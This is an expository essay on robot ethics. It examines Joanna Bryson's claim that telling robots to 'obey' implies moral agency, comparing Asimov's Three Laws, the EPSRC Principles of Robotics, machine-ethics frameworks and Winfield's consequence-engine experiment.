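# Whether telling robots to obey implies that they are moral agents

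## The Second Law and the objection to the word "obey"

The second of the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction requires robots to obey human orders. Most criticism of the Laws concerns whether they would work, but Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write a set of British principles for robotics, objected in 2016 to the word "obey". She argued that talk of a robot obeying already treats it as a moral agent, meaning a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for what it does. In her view, robots are ordinary products, and the standards and laws for such products should cover them.

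### The Three Laws

All three Laws first appear together in a short story, Asimov's *Runaround* (1942). Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. The robot they sent to fetch it is running in circles around the selenium pool. To work out what has gone wrong, Powell goes back to the rules that lie deepest in every robot's "positronic" brain, Asimov's invented machinery of robot thought. Slightly shortened, they are:

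1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey the orders given it by human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The Laws are numbered by priority. A robot will refuse an order to hurt someone, and it will walk into danger if a person tells it to. Powell explains that danger sets up an electrical potential in the robot's brain that turns it back, while an order normally sets up a stronger potential that sends it forward. Because the potentials vary in strength, they can balance. The robot on Mercury is an expensive model whose makers had strengthened its Third Law, and Donovan had given his order casually. The two potentials cancel out some way from the pool, so the robot circles.

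Each Law has "a robot" as its grammatical subject. The Laws mention human beings as people to protect and people who give orders, but they place no duty on the company that built the robot or the engineer who sent it out. By contrast, a safety standard for lawnmowers may describe what the blade guard has to withstand, but the manufacturer, not the lawnmower, has broken the standard if the guard fails.

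Asimov's characters talk about robots sometimes as machines and sometimes as people. When Donovan says that the circling robot is drunk, Powell replies that "a robot's only a robot" and that they can fix it once they find the fault. Yet the older robots in the station's basement answer commands with "Yes, Master". Powell explains that their makers, who were fighting a threatened ban on robots on Earth, built "good, healthy slave complexes" into them. The word "obey" fits talk of masters and slaves better than talk of electrical potentials, and Bryson's complaint starts from there.

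### Bryson's remark and its setting

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC) and one for arts and humanities (AHRC), held a retreat where participants drafted five Principles of Robotics for those who design, build and use robots. The text went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues published it in print in 2017 as *Principles of robotics*. The drafters considered Asimov's Laws and doubted that a robot could obey every human order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. Their main objection was that the Laws try to make robots behave in certain ways "as if they were people", when any real law must apply to the humans who design and use robots.

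Five years later, the UK's society for artificial intelligence research, the AISB, held a workshop in Sheffield to revisit the Principles. The call for papers included the question of whether the Principles were right to describe robots as tools and products. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) describes a heated argument among the participants over whether a robot could ever be more than a tool or product. Bryson, who was on the organising committee, presented a commentary there on 4 April 2016 and also posted it on her blog.

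That commentary, Bryson's *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), discusses the Principles one by one and presents the first three as corrections of Asimov. Under the heading "The principle of compliance", she notes that his Second Law is about carrying out orders and objects that "even the notion of obeying implied moral agency". She says the drafters' replacement originally meant that "robots are ordinary technology and conform to ordinary standards and laws". The published principle is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and that people should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.

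This changes more than the verb. Asimov's rule is about what a robot does when someone gives it an order. The replacement is about whether the robot, as designed and operated, meets the law's requirements, and it no longer mentions the person giving the order. That doesn't matter for a kettle, because nobody gives a kettle instructions that it has to interpret. But for a robot that takes spoken orders, the new wording still leaves open which orders the robot should carry out and who is responsible for the result.

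Bryson gives no argument for the remark, which is half a sentence in a commentary on policy. It may be a claim about meaning, that only a moral agent can obey, or a claim about effect, that people who hear of robots obeying will come to think of them as moral agents, whether or not they are. The rest of the commentary gives more support to the claim about effect. Bryson recalls that the academics at the retreat worried most about the charisma of robots and the confusion it caused, and she writes that the second principle came to convey the danger of "AI mistaken for a moral subject". The two claims need different evidence, because the word "obey" could lead many people to think of robots as moral agents even if its meaning doesn't imply that they are.

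Even Boden and colleagues, who drafted the principles, use "obey" in their notes on the second principle, writing that people can make sure robots' actions "are designed to obey the laws humans have made". This is probably just common loose usage, but it shows how little the verb need mean in ordinary speech.

Bryson also limits her claim. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, the journal version of the commentary, Bryson (2017) argues that commercially manufactured robots *should not* be responsible parties under the law, and adds that the Principles do not cover every conceivable robot. On what may be called the product view, a robot's response to instructions is the behaviour of a manufactured article for which people are responsible. This view is therefore partly a recommendation about what to make and sell, and it does not rest on a proof that no machine could ever be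 an agent.

### Agents, patients and subjects

An ordinary adult is the everyday example of a moral agent, since it makes sense to blame her if she breaks a promise for no good reason. Philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) adopt a demanding and widely held account, on which a moral agent understands its duty and is motivated from within to act on it. On this account, a machine would not qualify merely because its conduct lines up with moral values. They acknowledge that some philosophers require less and attribute some degree of moral agency to current AI systems.

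A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and to which they owe something. Infants and dogs are both moral patients. Nobody blames a baby for screaming through the night, but a parent who leaves it hungry wrongs it. Here too, the example is more certain than the theory behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the common view is that infants have full moral status, yet no existing theory explains why they have it without also extending it to most animals.

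Gunkel and Bryson, in *Introduction to the special issue on machine morality*, define a "moral subject" as a moral agent, a moral patient or both. Most adults are both. A dishwasher is neither, because it does no wrong when it leaves the plates dirty and isn't wronged when its owner runs it every night. One explanation, which the account in *Moral status* applies to cars and paintings, is that such things have no interests. Nothing can go well or badly for them, so there is nothing to consider on their behalf.

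Bryson's remark mentions only agency. Showing that a robot is not a moral agent would leave open whether anyone can wrong it, because the dog is not an agent on the demanding account either, and people can certainly wrong a dog. The dog is also an awkward case for the remark because dogs obey commands, at least in ordinary English. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) says that pets "obey or disobey" the human norms they have learned, and that they can be good or bad in doing so, provided they have shown that they can choose between the alternatives. That condition requires much more than doing what the command says.

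### Moral responsibility and legal liability

Resnik and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "responsible" using the case of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage but is not morally responsible for it, because a three-year-old cannot yet make decisions on moral principles. The parent may well be morally responsible, having failed in a duty to supervise. On their account, to be morally responsible for an act, one must have helped to cause it, be a moral agent, and have had a relevant duty.

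Someone is legally liable when the law requires them to pay compensation or face a penalty. Liability often falls on the person who is morally to blame, as it might on the parent in the shop, but not always. The law may make a manufacturer pay for a defect that no reasonable person at the firm could have caught. Someone can also be liable for damage done by a thing that is not an agent of any kind. Bryson points out that if a dog or a car kills a child, its owner has not committed murder but may have to answer for negligence or manslaughter, and she asks why a robot should be any different.

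The Principles treat moral and legal responsibility together. According to the drafters' notes, when a robot breaks the law, "legal and moral" responsibility always lies with one or more human beings. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, objected that the Principles should have separated legal obligations from ethical demands. The objection has some force for the question of obeying, because legislatures can change legal responsibility without changing moral responsibility. In February 2017 a committee of the European Parliament accepted a report that suggested a category of "electronic persons" for some autonomous robots. A parliament could create such a category, much as the law already treats companies as persons, without establishing whether any robot can do wrong.

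### Complying and obeying

From here on, to comply is to do what an instruction says, whatever the cause. To obey in the strict sense is to do what somebody orders *because* they ordered it, taking the order as a reason to act. Suppose a host asks two guests to leave at midnight. The first was going anyway. The second would have liked to stay, but leaves because the host asked. Both comply, and they look the same from across the street, but only the second guest obeys.

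If "obey" means only "comply", Bryson's remark is false as a claim about meaning, because many things that comply are not moral agents. A lift, for example, complies when a passenger presses the button for the fourth floor, without weighing the request. The remark is worth arguing about only if "obey" is used in the strict sense of treating an order as a reason, which looks like something that agents do. It is less clear whether only *moral* agents can do it.

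The text of the Second Law does not settle which sense of "obey" Asimov needed. Powell's account of potentials and counterpotentials describes rather mechanical compliance, but the old robots that say "Yes, Master" are at least playing the part of something that obeys.

Not everyone would give the difference so much weight. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* draws a similar distinction between behaviour that conforms to moral values and the agent's internal reasons and intentions. It argues that everyday praise and blame depend on the behaviour, together with a sensitivity to approval and disapproval, and that this supports a limited kind of moral agency. On this view, a machine might have some claim to agency without ever taking an order as a reason, but it would still need some equivalent of being hurt by blame, which the lift does not have.

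### What hangs on the word

The most immediate worry is that the word "obey" could misplace blame. If a robot obeys, it seems that it could have disobeyed, so a person it hurts may blame the robot instead of whoever built or sent it. Bryson gives the case of citizens fooled into blaming a robot, rather than a politician, for needless deaths in war. The maker of a faulty product would have an interest in the same confusion.

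The word "obey" also bears on what people may build. People own robots, and Bryson holds that owning persons is plainly unethical, so she would have manufacturers avoid making robots that are persons in any morally important sense. If strict obedience did require a moral subject, a company advertising a truly obedient robot would be either describing it falsely or selling something it ought not to sell.

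What people owe a robot depends on whether it can be lonely. Bryson imagines an owner who hires a house sitter so that the robot will not be lonely. If the robot can no more be lonely than a dishwasher can, the owner has wasted money that someone else in the family may have needed. But if it can be lonely, hiring the sitter is kind, and people who call the robot a "product" overlook an obligation to it.

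Three positions recur in the debate. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral considerations into machines, hold that designers can give robots rules to follow. Bryson and her fellow drafters hold that such rules can bind only people. Some philosophers hold that if a being can truly obey, those who make it obey may be wronging it.

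## Asimov and machine ethics: robots that follow rules

Arguments for giving robots rules usually start from Asimov, but he explained his Laws in two different ways. In one story the Laws resemble a decent person's conscience, while in a later essay they are requirements that any tool should meet.

### The good man and the knife

In *Evidence*, a story in Asimov's (1950) *I, Robot*, a district attorney named Stephen Byerley is running for mayor, and a rival claims that he is a robot. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, explains why watching Byerley's behaviour may never prove it. Nobody can build a positronic brain without the three Laws, so if Byerley breaks one of them he is human. If he keeps them all, he may be a robot or "may simply be a very good man", because good people keep them too. Calvin says that a good person protects others, even at some risk, as the First Law requires. A good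 person also defers to proper authority, such as a doctor, an employer or the government, even when this is inconvenient, and she equates that with the Second Law. She equates the Third Law with the ordinary instinct of self-preservation.

Calvin's comparison of robots to good people is the most flattering reading of the Second Law, since it turns obedience into a virtue. But the comparison is loose. Calvin speaks of *proper* authority, while the Law covers orders from human beings in general, and a good person who gets an order from a stranger in the street will want to know what right the stranger has to give it. A good person could also have behaved badly, which Calvin's robots cannot do. She shows that the two would look alike from outside. Even the seemingly decisive test fails, because although Calvin declares Byerley human after he punches a heckler in front of a crowd, she later remarks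 to him that a robot could hit a man who was secretly another robot.

The story also contains a legal detail that fits Bryson's view better than Calvin's. The manufacturer leases its robots and never sells them, so it still owns them and is responsible for whatever they do. If Byerley is a robot, the manufacturer is responsible for his actions even though he is as good as the best of men.

Three decades later, in *The Three Laws*, a short piece for the home-computer magazine *Compute!*, Asimov (1981) says that the Laws apply to every tool people use. A knife, for example, has a handle so that people can use it safely. It has a sharp edge so that it cuts well, provided that the edge is safe. It is made of a tough material so that it survives the cutting, as long as the toughness doesn't make it less safe or useful. Asimov finds the same order of priorities in the United States Constitution,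 whose framers wanted it to prevent tyranny, respond to people's needs and last.

In the knife version, the Second Law no longer mentions orders or obedience. A knife "obeys" by cutting, and if it is blunt, the user complains to the cutler. Bryson wanted to replace the Second Law with a very similar requirement, that robots meet ordinary standards. But Asimov applied the point to more than simple tools. When people asked whether his Laws would govern robots that could choose between courses of action, he replied that the Laws were the only way rational people could deal with robots or anything else, which leaves people rather than robots to apply them.

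### Obedience as a balance of forces

In *Runaround*, a robot on Mercury circles a selenium pool because its drive to obey an order balances its drive to avoid danger. The robot is more like the knife than the good man, as some simple arithmetic shows. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Asimov.

Suppose that an order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength *c*. The danger pushes it away with strength *k/d*, where *d* is its distance from the pool and *k* combines how dangerous the place is with how cautious the makers have made the robot. Far from the pool the push is weak, so the robot walks in. Very near the pool the push is stronger than the pull, so the robot backs away. It comes to rest where the two are equal:

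*c = k/d*, and therefore *d = k/c*.

If *k* is 10, a casual order with *c* = 2 brings the robot to 5 units from the pool. An urgent order with *c* = 5 brings it to 2 units. (In this model even a very forceful order leaves a small gap, which is one respect in which it is cruder than the story.)

Powell and Donovan's first remedy also makes sense in these terms. The danger is carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, so they throw jars of oxalic acid behind the robot to make more of the gas and drive the robot out of its circle. If that doubles *k* to 20, the resting point for the casual order moves from 5 units out to 10. The robot retreats, but returns when the gas drifts off. Powell realises that he and Donovan can only shift the point of balance. He then walks out into the lethal sunlight, and the First Law, which overrides the other two, makes the robot rescue him. Later the men send it to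 a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

"Obedience" in this story is an equilibrium. The robot goes as far as the order pushes it, and Powell's explanation doesn't require it to think that he is entitled to give orders. The explanation also doesn't match the text of the Laws. As written, the Third Law gives way whenever it conflicts with the Second, so a robot that followed the text would have walked into the gas. The circling robot violates the written rule even though its brain works as its makers built it to. Powell seems to see this, because he tells the robot that it was not at fault when it cannot stop apologising.

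A defender of robot obedience can fairly answer that a soldier's brain also works by electrical potentials, and that a complete account of them would not show that the soldier never obeys. Describing a machine's mechanism therefore cannot by itself settle whether the machine obeys. That depends on whether the rule plays any part in how the machine arrives at its action or exists only in its designers' minds.

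### Who is following the rule?

That distinction is the foundation of machine ethics. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe the field as developing ethics for machines, in contrast to ethics for the people who use them. One of them, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, had earlier pointed out in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* that "adding an ethical dimension" to a machine could mean two things. The designer might follow an ethical principle and build limits into the machine accordingly, or might give the machine the principle, or a set of dilemmas with correct answers from which it can extract one, and leave it to guide its own actions. In the first case, Anderson says, it is the human being who follows the principle.

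A drug dispenser that cannot release more than a fixed dose has a built-in limit. The pharmacist chose that limit with patients in mind, but the dispenser has only a maximum setting. Anderson suggests that one sign of a machine following the principle itself is that it can make a judgement in a dilemma nobody has presented to it before. This test is a little too easy, since a thermostat can respond correctly to temperatures it has never been exposed to. The machine would also have to use the principle to reach its judgement.

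Anderson did not think that engineers should start with robots that act on principles of their own. She recommended programs that advise people, like one that she and two colleagues had written for health-care workers facing one particular kind of decision. With an adviser, a human being still makes the choice, and nobody has to decide what the machine's own moral status is. With a robot that acts on principles, somebody does, because most ethical theories require an agent to count itself among those affected, if it counts at all. (Anderson goes on to argue that imposing the Three Laws on a sufficiently advanced robot would be immoral.)

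The best reason not to rely on built-in limits alone is that instructions need interpreting. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's stories as a thought experiment in engineering and finds that their robots constantly have to use judgement. A robot must distinguish an order from a casual request. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins the controls, because it is far stronger than the person who gave the order. In another, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor, knocking the breath out of her but sparing her a much worse injury. No designer can list all such cases in advance, so something has to apply the rule on the spot, and often only the robot is there to do it.

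This is a strong argument for building machines that can work with rules, but a weaker one for considering them moral agents, because being answerable for the result takes more than skill at interpreting instructions.

### Kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, offered a vocabulary for the cases in between. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes:

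- *Ethical impact agents*, whose actions have good or bad effects whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents*, which have safety or security built into their design. A cash machine checks that the customer has the money and often limits what she can withdraw in a day.
- *Explicit ethical agents*, which can pick out the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
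- *Full ethical agents*, which make such judgements and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adults are the standard example.

Asimov's knife is at most an implicit agent in Moor's scheme. *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, puts the blunt plastic knife from an airline meal in that category. Moor, however, classes Asimov's robots as explicit agents, because they consult ethical guidelines before they act. In his view, explicit agents act *from* ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them. The label suits the robots Calvin describes but is harder to apply to the one on Mercury, which consults nothing and resolves its conflict by going round in circles.

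In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish operational morality from functional morality. A machine has operational morality when the people who design and deploy it have settled the moral questions beforehand. It has functional morality when it has some capacity of its own to assess and respond to moral considerations, though it is still not a full moral agent. A hospital delivery robot that stops whenever someone steps in front of it has operational morality. If it could also weigh the risk of blocking a fire exit against the risk of delaying a patient's medicine, and choose where to wait, it would have a degree of functional morality.

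Wallach and Allen use this to argue that ordinary product safety is not enough. They say that an autonomous machine must be "cognisant" of the harm its actions might do and must choose its actions accordingly (quoted in Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*). Bryson could accept nearly all of this, because a robot would still be a product even if its manufacturer had to build in a capacity to foresee harm, just as car makers have to fit brakes. Wallach and Allen themselves allow that words such as "cognisant" may apply to machines only as metaphors.

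Moor would test a robot as people test a human adviser, by comparing its decisions with those of competent people or, better, by asking it to justify its own. He expects robots to do well in some areas and badly in others, and he suggests disaster relief as a promising area because the human response to Hurricane Katrina was dangerously incompetent. In 2009 he thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense. AI models that take instructions in ordinary language have since weakened that objection considerably. Some developers now give the models that control robots a written set of rules, known as a robot constitution.

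### Agency without a mind

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further and proposed calling some machines moral agents without asking whether they have minds. Their method depends on a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. A household robot that learns from experience might qualify as a moral agent, but a basic lift does not, because it responds to its buttons without changing its own rules.

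Bryson's inference from obeying to moral agency is much less troubling on Floridi and Sanders's account. A robot that adapts to its owner's orders could well be a moral agent in their sense, but they separate moral agency from responsibility, so nobody would have grounds to blame the robot instead of its maker. However, they use the term differently from Bryson, whose worry about misplaced blame assumes that moral agents are answerable for what they do. If moral agency does include being answerable, Floridi and Sanders have described something less than moral agency.

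Their choice of level is also open to question. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* compares the view of a user, who sees only what the machine does, with that of its designer, who can see the table of instructions that controls it. A machine with a fixed table may look much like a human agent to a user, but the designer can see that the machine cannot alter the table. The paper concludes that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. That seems right for such machines, and it matters for robots that take orders because the person giving the orders normally has only the user's view.

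Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of computing, raised a more basic objection in 2006. She argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents, because an agent's action starts from an intention to act and a computer has no such intention of its own. Unlike a rock, however, a computer isn't morally neutral, because its designers have built their purposes into it and its users put those purposes into effect. When a robot carries out an order, then, a moral assessment has to consider the maker and the person who gave the order as well as the machine's behaviour. Brey (2014) similarly calls artefacts "moral factors" in a network of people and things. He expects that some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation, though they will probably still lack features that full moral agents need.

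Moor answers objections of this sort by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program has neither consciousness nor free will, yet it plays well because it only needs to get the right information and process it properly. Moor asks why ethics should be different. He adds that people need free will partly to resist temptation, and engineers could build robots that have no temptations.

The comparison works for the quality of decisions but doesn't address Johnson's point, because people expect a moral agent to answer for hurting someone and don't expect a chess program to answer for losing a bishop. Moor more or less concedes this when he discusses responsibility. He says that a robot that fell short of full agency could be causally responsible for harm, and that its owners could then repair or reprogram it. People don't treat a reckless driver that way. Moor and Johnson are therefore closer than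 their labels suggest, since he defends the competence of robots and she denies that they can answer for what they do.

A better reply to Johnson is that when a robot extracts a principle from examples and applies it to a case nobody foresaw, it is hard to say that anyone intended that particular act. But a general purpose may be enough. A company that sells a self-driving car intends it to cope with roads its engineers have never seen, so it can hardly disown the car's behaviour just because a road was new.

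### A robot built on the First Law

In 2014 Winfield, who had helped draft the British Principles of Robotics, tested with two colleagues how far a real machine could get with a version of Asimov's First Law. Winfield and colleagues gave a robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that predicts what will happen after each action it might take. They explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both near a hole. Each possible action gets two danger scores, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

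| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

The robot then uses a short rule to choose an action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the human. Here it goes ahead and right, accepting a minor collision to prevent a fall.

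For the actual trials, the team used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. Twice a second, A's software simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. The team scored these moves with mathematical potential functions. One drew A towards its destination, and a stronger one drew it towards any robot in danger. This resembles Powell's explanation in Asimov's "Runaround", in which the Laws act as competing potentials of different strengths.

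On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route on every run and cut across H's path, triggering H's collision avoidance and turning it away. The team then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H, and ran the trial 33 times. A saved both in 3 runs (9 per cent) and only one in 16, so it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs. In the other 14, both went into the hole, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted by Gizmodo.

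*New Scientist* attributed the failures to the robot "fretting over its decision". According to Winfield and colleagues, however, A failed when its calculations favoured neither H nor H2, so that it headed for both and reached neither, much as two opposing pulls kept Asimov's robot circling. A succeeded in other runs largely because tiny random differences in starting position or timing made one robot register as endangered before the other.

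The experiment is a proof of principle with toy-sized machines. It provides little evidence about obedience, because nobody gave A any orders during the runs, so the Second Law played no part. But it shows that a machine can use a rule about the safety of others in its calculations, and can put itself at risk as a result.

The 2014 paper describes the robot only as "minimally ethical" and does not suggest that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. A year later, on Robohub, Winfield argued that it counts as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme, because it models consequences and chooses between them by rules. He denied that it is a full ethical agent, since it can neither choose how to behave nor justify what it did, and called it an "ethical zombie". In an interview for Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield*, he said that a robot programmed to behave ethically can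 still be ethical, but that his robots, unlike adults, can't choose whether to be. He made the same contrast for Hutt (2016), in *How to build an ethical robot*.

Even calling A an "explicit agent" seems generous. Moor expects such an agent to be sensitive to a variety of situations and to give reasonable answers when principles conflict. A dealt with one kind of hazard, on a map the team had programmed in advance, and when two claims on it conflicted, it often satisfied neither. Most of the rule-following was also the designers' by Anderson's distinction. They had decided what counted as danger and that danger to the human should outweigh danger to the robot, while A made the predictions and calculations.

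The team could easily have added a rule for choosing between H and H2. They left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical reasons, not engineering convenience, and they wanted roboticists and ethicists to work on such rules together. Such a rule might have let A save one of the two on nearly every run, but the people who wrote it would have decided which one.

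## The Principles of Robotics: rules for people who make and use robots

If the people who write a robot's rules decide what counts as danger and whom to save first, they could also address the rules to themselves. Robin Murphy, a computer scientist who works on robots, and David Woods, a systems engineer, partly did this in 2009 when they rewrote Asimov's three Laws. Hedlund and Persson drew on that version in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?* (2024) to write Laws that bind developers.

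### Responding to people by their roles

Murphy and Woods complained that Asimov relied on the robot's own moral judgement (functional morality) and neglected the decisions of the people who build and deploy it (operational morality). The First Law makes the robot responsible for safety in all its dealings with humans. That isn't how people behave after an accident. They treat the robot as a device and look for whoever set it up badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. (Manufacturers, Murphy and Woods added, still commonly blame human error even when the machine was running on its own.)

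Their replacements, slightly shortened, are:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control and fits the first two laws.

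The first was partly aimed at colleagues. Some research groups preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. In 1995, one university team had a car driving itself from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles, but had to stop in Kansas because it had not obtained all the permits.

Under the second law, not everything a person tells a robot counts as an order from a superior to a subordinate. A robot could ignore a hacker completely, ask someone who exceeds his authority to have a superior confirm the request, or warn a bystander that interfering with a police robot may be an offence. The third law allows that people should not always have full control. For example, an aircraft's software may stop a pilot from overriding it when there is no time for a human to react.

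Only the first of these laws has a human being as its subject. The other two begin with "a robot must", although engineers could read them as specifications. They also require a more capable machine than Asimov's Second Law does, as Murphy and Woods noticed with some irony. Besides understanding an order, their robot has to work out who is giving it and what that person may ask for. "Respond" is a more neutral verb than "obey", but a robot that asks for a superior's confirmation looks, if anything, more like something that recognises authority than a robot that does whatever anyone tells it.

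Murphy and Woods also set a condition for moral agency that doesn't mention consciousness. People make decisions knowing that others may ask them to explain what they did, and they share expectations about what makes an explanation adequate and what happens to someone who fails to give one. To count as a moral agent, a robot would have to demand and give such explanations *personally*. Moor's suggestion that people should test a robot by asking it to justify its decisions covers only part of this condition. A hospital robot might explain very well why it dropped a tray, but if the ward sister rejected the explanation, she would hold the manufacturer responsible rather than the robot.

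### Who wrote the Principles, and why

The Principles of Robotics go further in making people the subject of the rules. Fourteen people wrote them, including computer scientists, roboticists, a lawyer, a philosopher, a media scholar, a performance specialist and a representative of a robotics company. According to Bryson, the research councils called the 2010 meeting because they feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that the economy would suffer. Nobody had asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, so the group spent much of the final day writing one.

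Bryson says the government wanted to move media attention from fear of robots towards their safety. The participants themselves brought up the rule against deceiving users and the claim that robots are not responsible parties under the law. She knows of no author who is entirely happy with the result. Boden and colleagues present the principles as a "living document" meant to inform debate, and call them rules for robotics, "not robots".

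The drafters object that Asimov's Laws address robots as if they were people. They also call the Laws unworkable, since no robot could know every way a person might come to harm, and point out that Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes.

The two practical complaints give only limited support to rules for people, because manufacturers cannot foresee every harm either, and companies often find loopholes in laws written for humans. People can still take reasonable precautions, explain them to a court and pay compensation if they fall short. The case for such rules therefore depends mainly on the objection to treating robots like people, but Boden and colleagues treat it as obvious that responsibility does not lie with robots and do not argue for it.

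### From three Laws to five Principles

Each Principle comes in a semi-legal version and a simpler one for the general public. The table combines and shortens the two.

| Asimov's Law | Principle |
|---|---|
| First: a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm | 1. People should not design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security |
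| Second: a robot must obey human orders | 2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights |
| Third: a robot must protect its own existence | 3. Robots are products, and people should design them using processes that assure their safety and security |
| None | 4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and people should not design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users |
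| None | 5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot |

The pairing of the first three principles comes from Bryson. She says that robots are not responsible parties and so could not kill, but people could use them as tools for killing. Most of those present had pacifist sympathies and would have liked a complete ban on robots as weapons. But armies already used them, and the group came to accept that the document would have less influence if it opened with a principle known to be false.

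The first Principle omits the clause in Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot to let someone come to harm by doing nothing, and none of the other four Principles replaces it. A maker who wants a robot to rescue people, as Winfield did, is free to build one, but no Principle requires it.

The second Principle no longer mentions the person who gives a robot its orders, but the drafters' notes do. Boden and colleagues describe robots as tools for achieving goals that humans specify. They place responsibilities on users and owners as well as on designers and manufacturers, because a user may make a robot do things its designers did not foresee. For example, if a parent buys a robot for a child to play with, it is the parent's job to supervise.

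The notes also describe a care robot that watches a vulnerable person round the clock and sends the data to a hospital. This may be medically useful, but the designers have to weigh it against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. Suppose the hospital tells the robot to keep recording and the patient tells it to stop. Under Asimov's Second Law, the robot has to obey both orders and has no way to rank them unless one would lead to harm. Under the second Principle, the designers have to resolve the conflict beforehand with legal requirements in mind, perhaps by fitting an off-switch that the patient can reach.

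Bryson explains that the drafters focused the third Principle on protecting people from badly made robots, since robots have "no selves" to protect. A manufacturer should have exactly as much responsibility for a robot as for a car or a power tool. An owner may still want to protect an expensive robot from thieves and vandals, and an earlier draft would have secured the right to build in "self-defence". The group deleted that phrase because its members did not think anyone should arm a robot to protect itself, and they acknowledged that they were going further than existing law.

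The remaining two Principles are meant to ensure that users know a robot is a product. Boden and colleagues found the fourth the hardest to phrase. They worried that a robot toy might comfort someone who cannot keep a pet, and that its manufacturer might then claim the toy has needs that cost the family more money. For the fifth, they preferred the model of cars, whose keepers are on a national register in the UK, to that of dogs and cats, whose owners are not. A householder who finds an empty car embedded in the front wall can trace its owner through the number plate, and Bryson thinks the same should be true of a robot.

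### "Designed to obey"

"The Principles of Robotics" includes the rule that robots are not responsible agents, yet its comment on that rule describes robot actions as "designed to obey" human laws. If only a moral agent can obey, this wording is a slip, and an awkward one given the rule it explains.

The subject of "obey" in the note is the robot's *actions*, and an action cannot take anything as a reason. The sentence makes sense only if "obey" means "conform to", as it does when a physicist says that a falling stone obeys the law of gravity. The Principle itself uses "comply with", which could replace "obey" in the note without changing the meaning. According to the same sentence in the note, people design the actions to conform.

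Boden and colleagues use "obey" differently when they reject Asimov's laws and ask how a robot could "understand and obey" every human order. This use is closer to the strict sense because the robot must understand an order before carrying it out, although a machine might work out what an order requires and still only comply. The note on the second Principle therefore seems to use the word in a second, harmless sense. It is harmless partly because the sentence mentions the designers, whereas a newspaper headline saying that robots must obey the law would not.

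### When a robot takes over somebody's job

Rules for people depend on there being people in a position to keep them. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, accepts for the sake of argument that humans are responsible and robots are not, and points out that whenever a robot replaces a person, a machine that cannot be responsible takes the place of someone who could be. The responsibilities that went with the job then pass to other people or are overlooked.

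Her main example is dehydration, a common and serious problem among elderly hospital patients, some of whom have trouble reaching or managing their drinks. Suppose a hospital installs a robotic system to help. It never spills anything, scalds anyone or gives a patient too much. Patients drink more, and some begin to wet the bed. Staff fit catheters, which can cause incontinence, and patients who become incontinent in hospital rarely recover. Some need specialist accommodation and occupy hospital beds while they wait for it. Others fall on the way to the toilet at night.

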